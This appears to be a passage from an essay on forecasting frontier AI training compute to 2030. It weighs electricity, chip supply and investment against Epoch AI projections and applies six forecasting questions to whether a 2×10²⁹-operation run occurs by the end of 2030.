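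Electricity supply has also kept up so far. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, and Epoch AI assumes in a later projection that half of AI capacity is in the United States. This suggests that AI draws at least 10 gigawatts there, compared with the 9.5 gigawatts that the 2024 forecast implied by the end of 2026.

But the share assumed to be available for one run now looks too high. The same projection splits AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the largest company can give only a third of its capacity to one run, instead of 80 per cent, 30 gigawatts would leave 3.3 gigawatts for the run, slightly less than it needs. The two corrections nearly cancel, partly by luck.

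Chips look less likely to be the obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If its shipments grew at the wider market's rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would ship more than 400 million by the end of 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million would be available for one training run.

The 2024 study covered money only briefly, noting that companies would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. In its 2025 update, Epoch AI still thought the trends could continue to 2030, but it listed shortages of chips or energy, the automation of AI research, tight regulation and investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break. By late 2026, finance was a serious worry.

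*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts an earlier slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, as natural text runs out. Matching the progress made in the first six years or so after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. The forecast depends partly on whether reasoning training creates new abilities or mostly brings out ones the model already has.

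So the 2024 study has held up well as an estimate of what is feasible. It is much less clear whether companies are training models that large. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that some companies are not, but we can't tell from this how large the biggest runs were.

Causal forecasts are also biased, because people can list the inputs and obstacles they know about but not the inventions that nobody has made yet. The lithographers who expected printing chips with light to end understood the technology better than anyone, yet they were wrong for decades. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert judgement alongside extrapolation, and a large disagreement between the two methods is a good reason to check both.

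### Six questions, applied to training compute

The questions below cover the three approaches, ordered from easiest to hardest to answer. The example is whether anyone will complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030.

1. *What is growing, and how far does it have to go?* Epoch AI's trend puts the largest runs of late 2026 at about 3×10²⁷ operations. The target is 67 times higher, which takes growth of 2.9-fold a year for four years. If the largest run so far used only 10²⁶, the target is 2,000 times higher and growth would have to reach 6.7-fold a year, well above the recent fivefold. The starting point is therefore the biggest uncertainty, and only the companies know it.

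2. *How long has it grown at this pace?* About six years, if the clock starts in 2020. From 3×10²⁷, fivefold growth reaches the target in 2.6 years, around July 2029. By Lindy's law, the chance that the trend lasts that long is 6/8.6, or 70 per cent.

3. *How wrong have similar forecasts been?* If training compute behaved like Farmer and Lafond's technologies, with shocks in proportion to its speed, the date would typically be off by about a year and a half. The end of 2030 is about that much later than July 2029, so the forecast has some room for error. This stretches their results well beyond the speeds they studied.

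4. *Which input runs out first?* If American AI capacity grows from 10 gigawatts at the 47 per cent a year that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, it reaches 47 gigawatts by the end of 2030. A third of a third of that is 5.2 gigawatts, compared with the 3.8 the run needs. Money looks tighter. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost about $145 billion, though they could do other work before and after. Anthropic was already spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in late 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

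5. *What could replace it, does it already work, and who would pay?* Companies can link several sites if one has too little power. They can also replace much of the computation with better algorithms, which already work and save money. That would keep AI improving, but it would *end* this particular trend, because nobody would need such a large run.

6. *What observation would change the answer?* A run that takes seven months has to start by about May 2030, and large data centres take about two years to build. If no company is building or already has nearly 4 gigawatts for a single run by the middle of 2028, the answer is probably no, unless chips have become much more efficient by then. A company could also settle the first question sooner by publishing the size of its largest run.

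On this evidence the run is probably feasible, but the chance that anyone will want it is close to even. The run would become unlikely if a developer disclosed that the largest run of 2026 was nearer 10²⁶ than 3×10²⁷.
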